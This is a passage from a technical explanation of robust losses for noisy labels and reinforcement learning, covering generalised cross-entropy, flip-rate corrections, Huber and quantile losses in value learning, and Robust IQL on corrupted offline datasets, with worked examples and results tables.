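The theorem concerns expected loss, so it does not rule out a network that memorises every wrong label and has zero absolute error on its training data. In practice, the protection comes from how the network learns. Up to a constant factor, absolute error multiplies each record's cross-entropy gradient by p, the current probability of the recorded label. When p is near zero, the record therefore has almost no influence on the update, as in a redescending estimator.

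Correct labels on difficult examples lose their pull too. In an untrained network with 100 classes, p is about 0.01 for every record, so all the pulls are a hundredth of their usual size. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a network with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The network reached 40% accuracy after seven passes through the data with cross-entropy, but its best accuracy in 2,000 passes with absolute error was 38%.

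Their compromise is the generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals half the absolute error at q = 1. It multiplies each record's pull under cross-entropy by p^q. With their usual choice of q = 0.7, a record with p = 0.01 keeps 4% of that pull, compared with 1% under absolute error.

However, the losses no longer add up to a constant across the classes. For ten classes and q = 0.7, their sum varies between 11.4 and 12.9, so noise can move the minimiser. Under Zhang and Sabuncu's bound, with 40% uniform noise, the noisy minimiser's expected loss on clean labels is at most 0.11 above the best possible, where a single loss can reach 1.43. Raising q tightens the bound but slows learning and lowers accuracy on clean data.

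They also tried a truncated version, which ignores every record with p below 0.5. At the start of training this would discard nearly every record, so they first trained on all the data, for 40 passes with CIFAR-10 and 80 with CIFAR-100. The biweight needs a good starting point for the same reason.

### Correcting for known flip rates

If the flip rates are known, one can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Suppose inspectors record a damaged parcel as intact with probability a, and an intact one as damaged with probability b. Let D and I be the model's losses for the labels "damaged" and "intact". We want corrected losses D′ and I′ whose averages over the random flips equal the true losses:

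(1 − a) D′ + a I′ = D and b D′ + (1 − b) I′ = I.

Solving the two equations gives

D′ = ((1 − b) D − a I)/(1 − a − b) and I′ = ((1 − a) I − b D)/(1 − a − b).

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) introduced this correction for general losses and class-dependent noise. If a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and a model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy losses are D = 0.105 and I = 2.303, and the corrected losses are D′ = −0.522 and I′ = 2.616. For a truly damaged parcel, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.522) + 0.2 × 2.616 = 0.105 over the noisy labels, which equals D.

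The correction widens the gap between the two losses, since I′ − D′ = (I − D)/(1 − a − b), and this adds variance. If both flip rates equal r, the flips alone give the corrected loss a variance of r(1 − r)/(1 − 2r)² times the squared gap between the original losses. That factor is 0.14 at r = 10%, 6 at 40% and 625 at 49%. Averaging out the flips therefore takes about 43 times as many records at 40% as at 10%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and the correction is undefined because it divides by zero.

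Natarajan and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy that does not change the loss values. With the flip rates above, a parcel that is equally likely to be damaged or intact receives the label "damaged" with probability (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. A model of the noisy labels should therefore predict damage whenever the probability it assigns to that label exceeds 0.45 instead of 0.5. Weighting mistakes on the two labels differently has the same effect and requires tuning only one number.

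*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the correction to many classes. The flip rates form a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that class i receives label j. The backward correction multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of T, which for two classes gives the formulas above.

Their forward correction changes the predictions instead. It multiplies the predicted probabilities by the transpose of T to obtain the probability of each recorded label, and compares that with the label in the data. In the example, the model's 0.9 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If T has an inverse, a model that fits the noisy probabilities exactly must predict the true ones. The backward correction has a stronger guarantee, since its loss matches the clean loss on average for every model. But the forward loss behaves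 better, because for the label "intact" it cannot exceed −log 0.2 = 1.61 however sure the model is of damage, whereas the backward loss can fall without limit as a network memorises its labels.

If the flip rates are known, the forward correction can succeed even when most labels are wrong. Patrini and colleagues relabelled 60% of the images in each CIFAR-100 class as a related class. Cross-entropy reached 17% accuracy, the backward correction 37% and the forward correction 68%, about the same as with clean labels.

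The flip rates are usually unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate them by first training a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an image that this network assigns to the class with very high confidence, assume that it truly belongs there, and use the network's probabilities for that image as the estimated flip rates. In the experiment with 60% flips, the forward correction with estimated rates reached only 16% accuracy.

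The table shows test accuracies in per cent from Zhang and Sabuncu, who compared the losses under the same conditions. In the columns for class-dependent noise, 40% of the labels in each affected class are changed to one other class. On CIFAR-10, five of the ten classes are affected.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent |
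|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 82 | 80 | 48 | 43 |
| Absolute error | 67 | 46 | 9 | 8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87 | 77 | 62 | 47 |
| Truncated version | 88 | 82 | 63 | 48 |
| Forward, true flip rates | 85 | 88 | 55 | 71 |
| Forward, estimated rates | 83 | 84 | 31 | 34 |

Generalised cross-entropy beats even the exact correction under uniform noise, but it does worse than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, where knowing the flip rates helps most. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that when wrong labels all point to one similar class, the network becomes confident in them, and a loss that relies on confident predictions then preserves the errors.

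Memorisation limits the corrections as well. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if the correct label is the most likely one for each class, a network able to memorise its training data minimises the forward loss by fitting every noisy label. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes that training should not push the loss below the minimum that noise allows without memorisation. For the damaged parcels in the example, that minimum is an average forward loss of 0.50, but memorising the labels would bring it down to 0.20.

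Preferences between two responses are two-class labels, so the same correction applies to DPO. It fits reference answers in RLVR less well, because a wrong answer can be anything and there is no fixed set of classes between which to count flips, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*.

### Why convex losses can fail

In 2010, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that randomly flipped labels can make a linear classifier fail when it is trained with any convex potential, meaning a smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as the classifier's score for the recorded label rises. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is one example. For each such loss and any flip rate above zero, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly before the flips, but training on the flipped labels produces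 a classifier that does no better than guessing.

An example of the kind they used has three types of record, all truly positive. A quarter of the records have the input (1, 0), a quarter (0.05, 0.25) and half (0.05, −0.05). The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "positive" when this is above zero, so the weights (1, 0) classify every record correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, the logistic loss is smallest at weights of about (2.9, 3.5). These weights give the third type a score of −0.03, so that half of the data is misclassified.

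A large w₁ incurs a high loss on the flipped labels at (1, 0). When w₁ is 2.9, it adds only 0.15 to the scores of the other two types, so raising w₂ to improve the second type's score still reduces the loss. The second type is half as common as the third, but its second coordinate is five times as large. This is a form of the leverage problem in Huber regression, but it arises here without any extreme inputs.

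van Rooyen and colleagues replied with a convex loss that escapes the theorem. Their unhinged loss is 1 − s for a positive label and 1 + s for a negative one, where s is the score. The two always sum to 2, so the loss is symmetric. It is not a convex potential because it falls below zero without limit, and one therefore has to restrict the size of the weights. They prove that, up to scaling and shifting, no other convex loss for two classes is symmetric. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar uniqueness result for any number of classes.

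Under the unhinged loss, the best weights point in the direction of the average of all inputs, with negatively labelled inputs multiplied by −1. Flipping 10% of the labels at random shrinks this average by a fifth but doesn't change its direction. In the example, the direction is (0.29, 0.04), which classifies all three types correctly.

Van Rooyen and colleagues drew 800 training records from a dataset of this kind and flipped 40% of the labels. Classifiers trained with the hinge loss, the standard loss of support vector machines, misclassified 42% of the test records on average, while those trained with the unhinged loss misclassified none. But the unhinged loss produces a crude classifier, an average of the inputs. On one of their benchmark datasets, its error was 19% even with clean labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss.

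A strong penalty on large weights also avoids the problem, because it makes ordinary convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. A sufficiently flexible model avoids it too if the noise is uniform and there are enough data. The theorem therefore matters more for simple models, such as a linear reward model on fixed features, than for large networks.

### Gradient clipping as a Huber loss

Engineers often clip gradients to keep training stable, scaling down any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. Clipping limits the effect of each record, but Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) show in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that it does not in general protect against wrong labels. For a linear model that learns from one record at a time, clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss with a straight line wherever it is too steep. The same change turns the squared loss into the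 Huber loss. A convex loss Huberised in this way is still convex, and Menon and colleagues prove that Long and Servedio's result still applies to it.

The logistic loss shows why clipping helps little. When a confident prediction doesn't match the label, the loss is already almost a straight line in the score, with a slope close to 1. Clipping reduces the slope, but the loss still grows without limit.

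Menon and colleagues' alternative, partial Huberisation, clips the slope of the loss with respect to the probability p instead of the score. For a cap m, the loss is −log p when p is above 1/m, and 1 + log m − mp otherwise. A single label's loss is therefore at most 1 + log m, or 1.69 for m = 2. As a function of the score, the loss flattens out, so labels that the model strongly contradicts contribute almost no gradient. Under uniform noise, the excess loss of the best clean model on the noisy data is bounded by a nonzero constant, which is a weaker guarantee than a symmetric loss gives.

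The table gives their test accuracies in per cent, with clean labels and with 40% uniform noise.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92 | 61 | 67 | 30 |
| Cross-entropy with clipping | 88 | 57 | 29 | 15 |
| Absolute error | 91 | 84 | 12 | 6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 92 | 81 | 70 | 52 |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy | 92 | 84 | 66 | 44 |

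Clipping did worse than no clipping in all four columns. But the threshold was so low that it more than halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, so the test gives little evidence about milder clipping. Menon and colleagues also caution that their negative theorem describes a worst case, and that clipping the average gradient of a batch of records is not equivalent to any change of the loss.

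Results also vary widely between laboratories. Networks trained with absolute error reached 98% accuracy on MNIST with 60% noise in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, but only 10% in Menon and colleagues', which used a different network and training method. Cross-entropy reached 82% on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise in Zhang and Sabuncu's tests and 61% here. Early stopping probably explains part of that gap, because Zhang and Sabuncu reported each network at the point where its validation accuracy was highest, before it had memorised many wrong labels. If so, stopping in time can improve accuracy about as much as using a better loss.

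### Real annotation errors

In all these experiments the researchers flipped the labels themselves, mostly at rates that did not depend on the image. Patrini and colleagues also tested their corrections on Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes in 14 classes with naturally occurring label errors. They estimated the flip rates from 50,000 images that also had clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 68.9% accuracy, the backward correction 69.1% and the forward correction 69.8%. Training with cross-entropy on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%, and training on the million noisy labels with the forward correction and then on the clean ones gave 80.4%. The correction itself gained less than a point over cross-entropy, compared with more than 50 points in the CIFAR-100 experiment with known flip rates. One likely reason is that real errors depend on the image as well as its class, while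 the estimated flip rates depend only on the class.

Bounded losses do not need such a table, and they can help against artificial noise that depends on the image. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities, which also limits the loss from any single label. This raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 68.4% to 86.6% under input-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, and the paper also found improvements on real-world label noise. Later, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* turned generalised cross-entropy into a symmetric loss that moves smoothly between the unhinged loss and absolute error, and reported promising results on both natural and artificial noise. On Clothing1M, however, a relatively small set of clean labels helped far more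 than a better loss.

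## What does the Huber loss do in value learning?

The Huber loss entered deep reinforcement learning with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained it by regression on Bellman targets. The error for each record is u = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where an older copy of the network estimates the value of the next state. Gradient descent on half the squared error would change the parameters in proportion to u ∇Q(s, a). Mnih and colleagues first clipped u to between −1 and 1, which changes the update to ψ(u) ∇Q(s, a), where ψ is the clipped score of Huber's estimator with δ = 1. Clipping the error is therefore equivalent to training on the Huber loss.

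They wanted to keep optimisation stable. Because scores differ greatly between games, the team also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which limits the size of the updates and makes it easier to use one learning rate for all games. They were not defending against false records, since the game software reports its scores correctly.

The clip limits only the error. The gradient ∇Q has the same role as the input in a regression, so a record with a large gradient still has leverage. The target also moves during training because it contains the network's own estimates. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) points out that the procedure as a whole does not minimise any known loss, and that nobody has worked out in general where it settles. In small examples, however, we can calculate where it settles.

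### Rare rewards

Suppose an action returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The mean return is 1 and the median is 0. With a threshold of δ = 1, the Huber estimate T is the value at which the downward pull of the zeros, 0.9 × T, equals the upward pull of the tens, 0.1 × 1, so T = 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. For larger thresholds the estimate is δ/9, until it reaches the mean at δ = 9, the distance between the mean and 10. Below that threshold, making the large return larger doesn't change the estimate, so with δ = 1 a return of 10,000 in place of 10 would also give 0.11.

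The Huber estimate is the same whether or not the tens are correct. If they come from a faulty sensor and the true return is always 0, the Huber loss reduces the error from 1 to 0.11. But if they are real, it removes 89% of the action's value, and an agent offered a certain 0.5 instead would wrongly take it. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 has a mean of 1 but a Huber estimate of 1/99. All the paper's experiments use squared error.

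Rare penalties produce the opposite bias. If the cart's collisions are real, the expected reward in room 3 is −0.1, but the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 9.99.

The bias disappears when the targets are symmetric around their mean or do not vary. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that walks along the edge of a cliff and receives a large penalty whenever it steps off. The agent only needs to learn that stepping off is worse than continuing along the edge. With squared error, a small network would use much of its capacity to fit the exact size of the penalty and would fit other states less accurately. A robust loss suits this problem because stepping off always brings the penalty, which is not a rare outcome of a usually good action.

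### How the bias accumulates

A constant bias b in the target has the same effect on the final values as adding b to the reward at every step, as *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) notes. The discounted biases add up to b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ = 0.99.

Suppose an agent stays in one state and plays the lottery at every step, with γ = 0.99. The true value of the state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The Bellman target is r + 0.99V, so the error is r − 0.01V. The Huber loss balances these errors when 0.01V = 0.11, which gives an estimate of 11.1. The bias of −0.89 per step therefore becomes a bias of −88.9 in the estimated value.

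Applying the same Huber loss to whole discounted returns would give an estimate of about 99, because each return is a sum of many independent rewards and so has a nearly symmetric distribution. Almost all of the error therefore comes from applying the loss to one-step targets.

If only one state has skewed rewards, its bias is multiplied by γ with each step back, like the error from room 3. The bias can change the agent's choices only if it differs between actions, as it does between a lottery and a certain payment.

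The way an agent samples its stored records can cancel the effect of the Huber loss. Prioritised replay reuses records with large errors more often than others, and *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the Huber loss to remove the resulting bias. If the agent draws records with probability proportional to the size of the error, counting errors below 1 as 1, a record with an error of 9 pulls with a force of 1 but is drawn nine times as often as a record with an error of 1 or less. In the lottery at T = 1, the tens pull the estimate up with 0.1 × 9 and the zeros pull it down with 0.9 × 1. These forces balance, so the estimate is the mean. Because large errors keep their full influence, this combination is not biased against rare rewards and does not protect against false ones.

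With squared error, prioritised replay exaggerates rare outcomes. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof gave agents a choice between a certain reward of 2 and a 1% chance of 100. The average return during training was 1.59 with prioritised replay, despite the usual partial correction, and 1.97 with uniform sampling, although both agents eventually learned the safe choice. Their remedy uses the priorities to choose which state and action to revisit, then picks one of the stored outcomes for that pair at random. This restored the average to 1.97. They also tested an approximate version on five simplified Atari games with added rare, large penalties that left the mean reward unchanged. It reduced the damage from prioritised replay in four of them.

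### Clipping averages instead of records

Patterson and colleagues avoid the skewness bias by averaging the errors within each state before applying the Huber function, whereas a DQN applies the function to each error and then averages. In the lottery, the average error is 1 − T, which is zero at T = 1 whatever the threshold. If every state has its own estimate, the squared, absolute and Huber versions of this objective all have the same solution, the true expected return.

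A learner usually sees only one next state per visit, so it cannot observe the average error directly. Patterson and colleagues therefore build on a way of rewriting the loss. If H is the Huber loss and x the average error in a state, then

2H(x) = max over h between −δ and δ of (2hx − h²).

The best h is x clipped to the range from −δ to δ. A second learned function can therefore predict the average error in each state, and the update uses its clipped prediction instead of the raw error.

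The choice of loss matters when states share parameters and no parameter setting fits all of them. In one test problem, where the agent could not tell two states apart, the squared-error solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber solution. In another, one state had a 1% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000, and the Huber solution was slightly better. Squared error was slightly better on two random walks where the returns had no outliers. Patterson and colleagues report that their full algorithm significantly outperforms deep reinforcement learning methods that clip individual errors.

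The method limits how much a state with large errors distorts the estimates of other states that share its parameters. It does not help in the state where a false reward occurs. If the cart keeps a separate estimate for each room, one faulty reward of −1,000 among a hundred records still gives an estimate of −0.1 for room 3.

### Quantiles of the return

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent the distribution for each state and action by N quantiles at evenly spaced levels, with N = 200 in their Atari experiments. Each quantile of the next state's return, multiplied by γ and added to the reward, serves as one target. If u is the difference between a target and the current estimate of the τ-quantile, the quantile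 Huber loss is

τ H(u) if u is positive, and (1 − τ) H(u) if u is negative.

The loss is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold δ and, up to a constant, equals the ordinary quantile loss for larger ones. Dabney and colleagues added the quadratic part because the slope of the quantile loss jumps at zero, which they suspected might hamper neural network training. On 57 Atari games, the median score was 211% of a human player's with δ = 1 and 199% with the pure quantile loss. The original DQN scored 79%, but it also used a different optimiser.

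These quantiles describe the distribution, including its outliers. The agent chooses actions by the mean of all the quantiles, so rare returns affect its choices again. With ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, the pure quantile loss represents the lottery as nine zeros and one ten, whose mean is 1. The quantile Huber loss with δ = 1 gives a mean of 1.10, while the ordinary Huber loss gives an estimate of 0.11.

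False rewards also affect the mean again. With 200 quantiles, a single false −1,000 among the cart's hundred records determines the two lowest quantiles, and the mean is −0.1, as with least squares. With ten quantiles, the lowest level is 5%, so the false record affects none of them and the mean is 10. Designers choose the number of quantiles for resolution, but this number also determines how rare an outcome must be before the agent overlooks it.

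To resist outliers, an agent would have to act on the median or discard the extreme quantiles, which would bias it against rare rewards. *GAINS* (2026), a method for training robots with human intervention, discards the highest quantiles of the target and sets the Huber threshold δ to the reward for success. Successes in its tasks are rare and their rewards are large, so the usual threshold would have limited their influence. The higher threshold limits the influence only of errors larger than that reward, such as those from severely overestimated values. Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment*, instead base the threshold on an estimate of the noise in the current and target quantiles.

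Quantile methods have an advantage when rewards are heavy-tailed but symmetric. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) compares ordinary value learning with a 128-quantile version on rewards drawn from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The quantile version has a much smaller mean squared error because a single extreme reward cannot move its estimates far.

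A large threshold is better in theory when the distribution is skewed. Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that neural networks trained with the Huber loss have reliable error bounds even when the noise has infinite variance, if the threshold is large enough. Their theorem assumes independent data with fixed targets, so it fits Huber regression in bandits, which are one-step decision problems, better than Bellman targets, which change with the network.

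### Classification instead of regression

Another approach replaces the regression with classification. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of possible values into bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and the estimated value is the mean of this distribution. The simplest way to encode a target is to put all the probability on the nearest bin, but this rounds the target's value. The two-hot method avoids this by splitting the probability between the two nearest bins. With bins at whole numbers, a target of 3.4 becomes 60% on 3 and 40% on 4. HL-Gauss centres a normal distribution on the target, which spreads the probability over about six bins. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the encoded target and the prediction.

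Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the encoded targets. In the lottery that average is 90% on 0 and 10% on 10, so the estimated value is 1. Classification therefore recovers the mean of a skewed return, apart from small errors caused by the bins and the ends of the range.

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the two-class version of this result for returns between 0 and 1. They warn against the absolute loss, because choosing actions by their medians is typically suboptimal. When the best policy almost reaches the maximum reward, their bound on the reward lost by the learned policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n with cross-entropy, where n is the number of records. With squared error, the error in the estimated values can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. Their only experimental task is balancing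 a pendulum.

Unlike squared error, cross-entropy has a bounded gradient with respect to the network's outputs, as *XQC* (2025) proves. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds smaller and less variable gradients with HL-Gauss than with squared error. These gradients make training more stable, but they do not make the final estimate robust, because training still converges on the mean of the encoded targets.

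The range of the bins limits how much an outlier can change the estimate. If the cart's bins run from 0 to 10 and the program moves any target outside this range to the nearest end, the false −1,000 counts as 0. The estimate for room 3 is then 9.9, and the cart correctly goes right. If the bins reach down to −1,000, the estimate is −0.1 and the cart turns left. Clipping the rewards to the same range would protect a squared-error learner equally well. Both methods require the designers to know which returns are possible, and if the collisions are real, the narrow range hides them.

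### Comparisons between the losses

*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) compared the losses in DQN agents trained with a newer optimiser, Adam, instead of the original RMSProp. Squared error did much better than the Huber loss on all four classic control tasks and all five games of MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari. On 60 full Atari games, Adam with squared error did far better than RMSProp with the Huber loss. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error, which may explain why Mnih and colleagues chose it.

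Farebrother and colleagues therefore used squared error with Adam as the baseline for HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss did better on Atari, online and offline, and raised peak performance on simulated robot manipulation by 67%. Two-hot targets did worse than squared error in the online games, so the benefit depends on how one encodes the target. In one offline test, they added a random amount between 0 and η to every reward, with η up to 1, and HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. Because this test added mild noise to every record, it gives little evidence about how HL-Gauss handles a small share of grossly false records.

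*Start Classifying* (2026) extends the comparison to language models. It trains a model on mathematics problems using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method whose baseline is a learned value function. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the runs differ only in how they train the value function. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

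| Training of the value function | Average accuracy | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| Nearest bin only | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| Two-hot | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| HL-Gauss | 18.7 | 48.1 |

Returns of 0 and 1 contain no outliers, and squared error already estimates the right quantity, the probability of success. *Start Classifying* attributes the gain to easier optimisation and better-calibrated estimates, since the squared-error version was overconfident about partial answers that were likely to fail. None of these losses corrects for a faulty checker. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, a model that always answers wrongly has an average reward of 0.1, and all five methods are trained to estimate that average.

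In October 2026 an automated search produced evidence for robust losses. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDISCOVER*, had a language model rewrite reinforcement learning programs and kept the versions that performed best. The winning programs used a robust loss for the value function in 16 of 17 tasks with soft actor-critic, a method for continuous control, and in all five tasks with PPO. In the remaining task, a simulated four-legged walker, the winning program kept squared error and improved performance by only 1.4%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not explored enough.

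The winning programs differed from their starting points in several other ways, so the search does not show how much the loss contributed. The median improvement for soft actor-critic was 40% when the search started from the team's own program, but only 2.6% on the nine tasks where it started from stronger public ones. This gap and the reversal between Adam and RMSProp suggest that the best loss depends heavily on the rest of the algorithm. All of these comparisons except the mild-noise test used correct rewards, so they mainly measure the effect on optimisation. Robust IQL, an offline method, uses the Huber loss specifically to handle corrupted data.

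## Can an agent learn from a corrupted fixed dataset?

An offline agent cannot collect new data, so it has to learn from its log despite the errors. Yang, Zhong and colleagues introduced Robust IQL in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023). It adds a Huber loss and two other changes to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method.

The first experiments tested existing methods on data in which 30% of the records had noise added to one element: the state, the action, the reward or the next state. EDAC and MSG, which train many Q-functions and lower an action's value when these disagree, lost more than 60% of their scores on average. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions and ignores the rewards, lost only 0.4%, but its scores were already low. IQL withstood corrupted states, actions and rewards fairly well and failed mainly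 when the next states were corrupted.

### How implicit Q-learning works

A Bellman target normally contains the value of the best action in the next state. Some actions never occur in the log, so the network has to estimate their values without data, and taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. An offline agent cannot correct these estimates by trying the actions. IQL, which trains three networks, avoids the problem by using only logged actions.

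The first network fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) by least squares. The second learns V(s) by expectile regression, which is like quantile regression with squared errors. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the logged actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. The third network is the policy, which imitates the logged actions with unequal weights. It maximises the average of

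exp(βA) log π(a|s), where A = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Yang and colleagues used τ = 0.7 and β = 3. Suppose the cart's log contains left turns, worth 7, and right turns, worth 8.1, equally often in room 1. Then V = 0.7 × 8.1 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.77, and the advantages are 0.33 for right and −0.77 for left. The weights are 2.69 and 0.10, so the policy goes right 96% of the time.

IQL's resilience comes mostly from its imitation step. When Yang and colleagues kept the expectile regression but trained the policy to maximise Q directly, the score fell almost to zero, well below that of behaviour cloning. Under weighted imitation, a false Q-value can give a logged action too much or too little weight, but it cannot push the agent towards an action that isn't in the dataset.

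### Why false next states do the most damage

Yang and colleagues compared the distributions of the Bellman targets after training. False rewards hardly changed the distribution, but false next states made it heavy-tailed. They measured this by the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It rises when extreme values are common. Datasets whose targets had a higher kurtosis generally led to much lower scores.

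A likely reason is that the noise creates next states that a robot could never reach, such as impossible combinations of joint angles and speeds. In a clean log, each next state is also the starting state of the following record, so V has been trained on it. For an impossible state, V(s′) is an extrapolation and may be far too high or far too low. Q is trained on this value and V is trained on Q, so the error carries over into later targets.

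The false rewards in these tests were also less harmful than they sound. The random attack replaced 30% of the rewards with draws between −30 and 30, which average zero, so the expected reward of every action became 0.7 times its true value. The adversarial attack reversed the sign of 30% of the rewards, which leaves 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true value. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so even least squares would find the best policy with enough data.

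### The three changes in Robust IQL

Robust IQL first normalises the observations by subtracting the mean from each coordinate of the states and next states and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps coordinates with large values from dominating. Earlier work found little benefit from normalisation on clean data, but it helped IQL in most of the tests with corruption.

The second change replaces the squared error for Q with the Huber loss. Yang and colleagues divide the usual formula by its threshold δ, so every error larger than δ has a gradient of magnitude 1. Under this formula, a small δ makes the loss close to absolute error, although their appendix describes it as close to squared error. In tests with all four elements corrupted, δ = 1 was best or nearly best. Scores with δ = 0.1 were closest to those of plain IQL, so if the code follows the formula, a nearly absolute loss helped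 least.

The third change concerns IQL's precaution of training two Q-functions and using the smaller value. Q-functions trained on the same log tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers their value and gives them less weight in the policy. If V stays the same, lowering Q by 1 divides a record's weight by e³, or about 20. In most tests, IQL did much worse with a single Q-function than with the minimum of two.

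Taking the minimum of two Q-value estimates did harm when the dataset contained false next states. Heavy-tailed targets make the two estimates differ widely, and the smaller one enters the next round of targets, so the reductions accumulate from step to step. Yang and colleagues observed that the estimated values kept falling, while a single Q-function remained more stable.

Robust IQL therefore trains K Q-functions, usually five, and uses a low quantile of their estimates. It sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and takes the value at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating when the position isn't a whole number. If the five estimates are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, α = 0.25 gives position 2 and a value of 6, and α = 0.1 gives position 1.4 and a value of 4.8.

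The penalty can then be made stronger or weaker. If the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum of two lies 0.56σ below their mean on average. With five estimates, the reduction is 0.90σ at α = 0.1, 0.50σ at α = 0.25 and zero at α = 0.5. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 or 0.25 in most of these tests, but 0.5, which removes the penalty, for the one-legged hopper with false next states.

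### What the experiments found

The main tests used three simulated robots, a half-cheetah, a walker and a hopper, from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience another agent collected while it was learning. In the random tests, noise shifted each coordinate of the chosen element by up to one standard deviation. In the adversarial tests, an optimiser searched the same range for the state, action or next state with the lowest value according to Q-functions trained on clean data. All agents ran their final tests in the uncorrupted simulator, with four random seeds. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

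The table averages the scores over the three robots.

| Corrupted element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

Data with false next states accounts for 59% of the total gain under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. With random false next states, the hopper's score rose from 1.3 to 51.5 and the walker's from 17.7 to 78.2. Training took only about 6% longer than with IQL.

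Other methods still outscored Robust IQL in some cases. With random false actions, EDAC scored 100.8 on the hopper to Robust IQL's 90.6, and MSG scored 52.0 on the half-cheetah to Robust IQL's 42.9. With adversarial false states, CQL scored 78.0 on the hopper to Robust IQL's 50.8. With random false states, behaviour cloning scored 33.4 on the half-cheetah to Robust IQL's 27.3.

Yang and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time. When states, actions, rewards and next states were all corrupted, removing the Huber loss reduced performance most. In separate tests, normalisation helped against every kind of corruption, while the Huber loss mainly helped with rewards and next states, and the quantile with states and actions. This fits the theory of M-estimators. False rewards and next states corrupt the regression target, whereas false states and actions corrupt the inputs, where the Huber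 loss does not protect against leverage.

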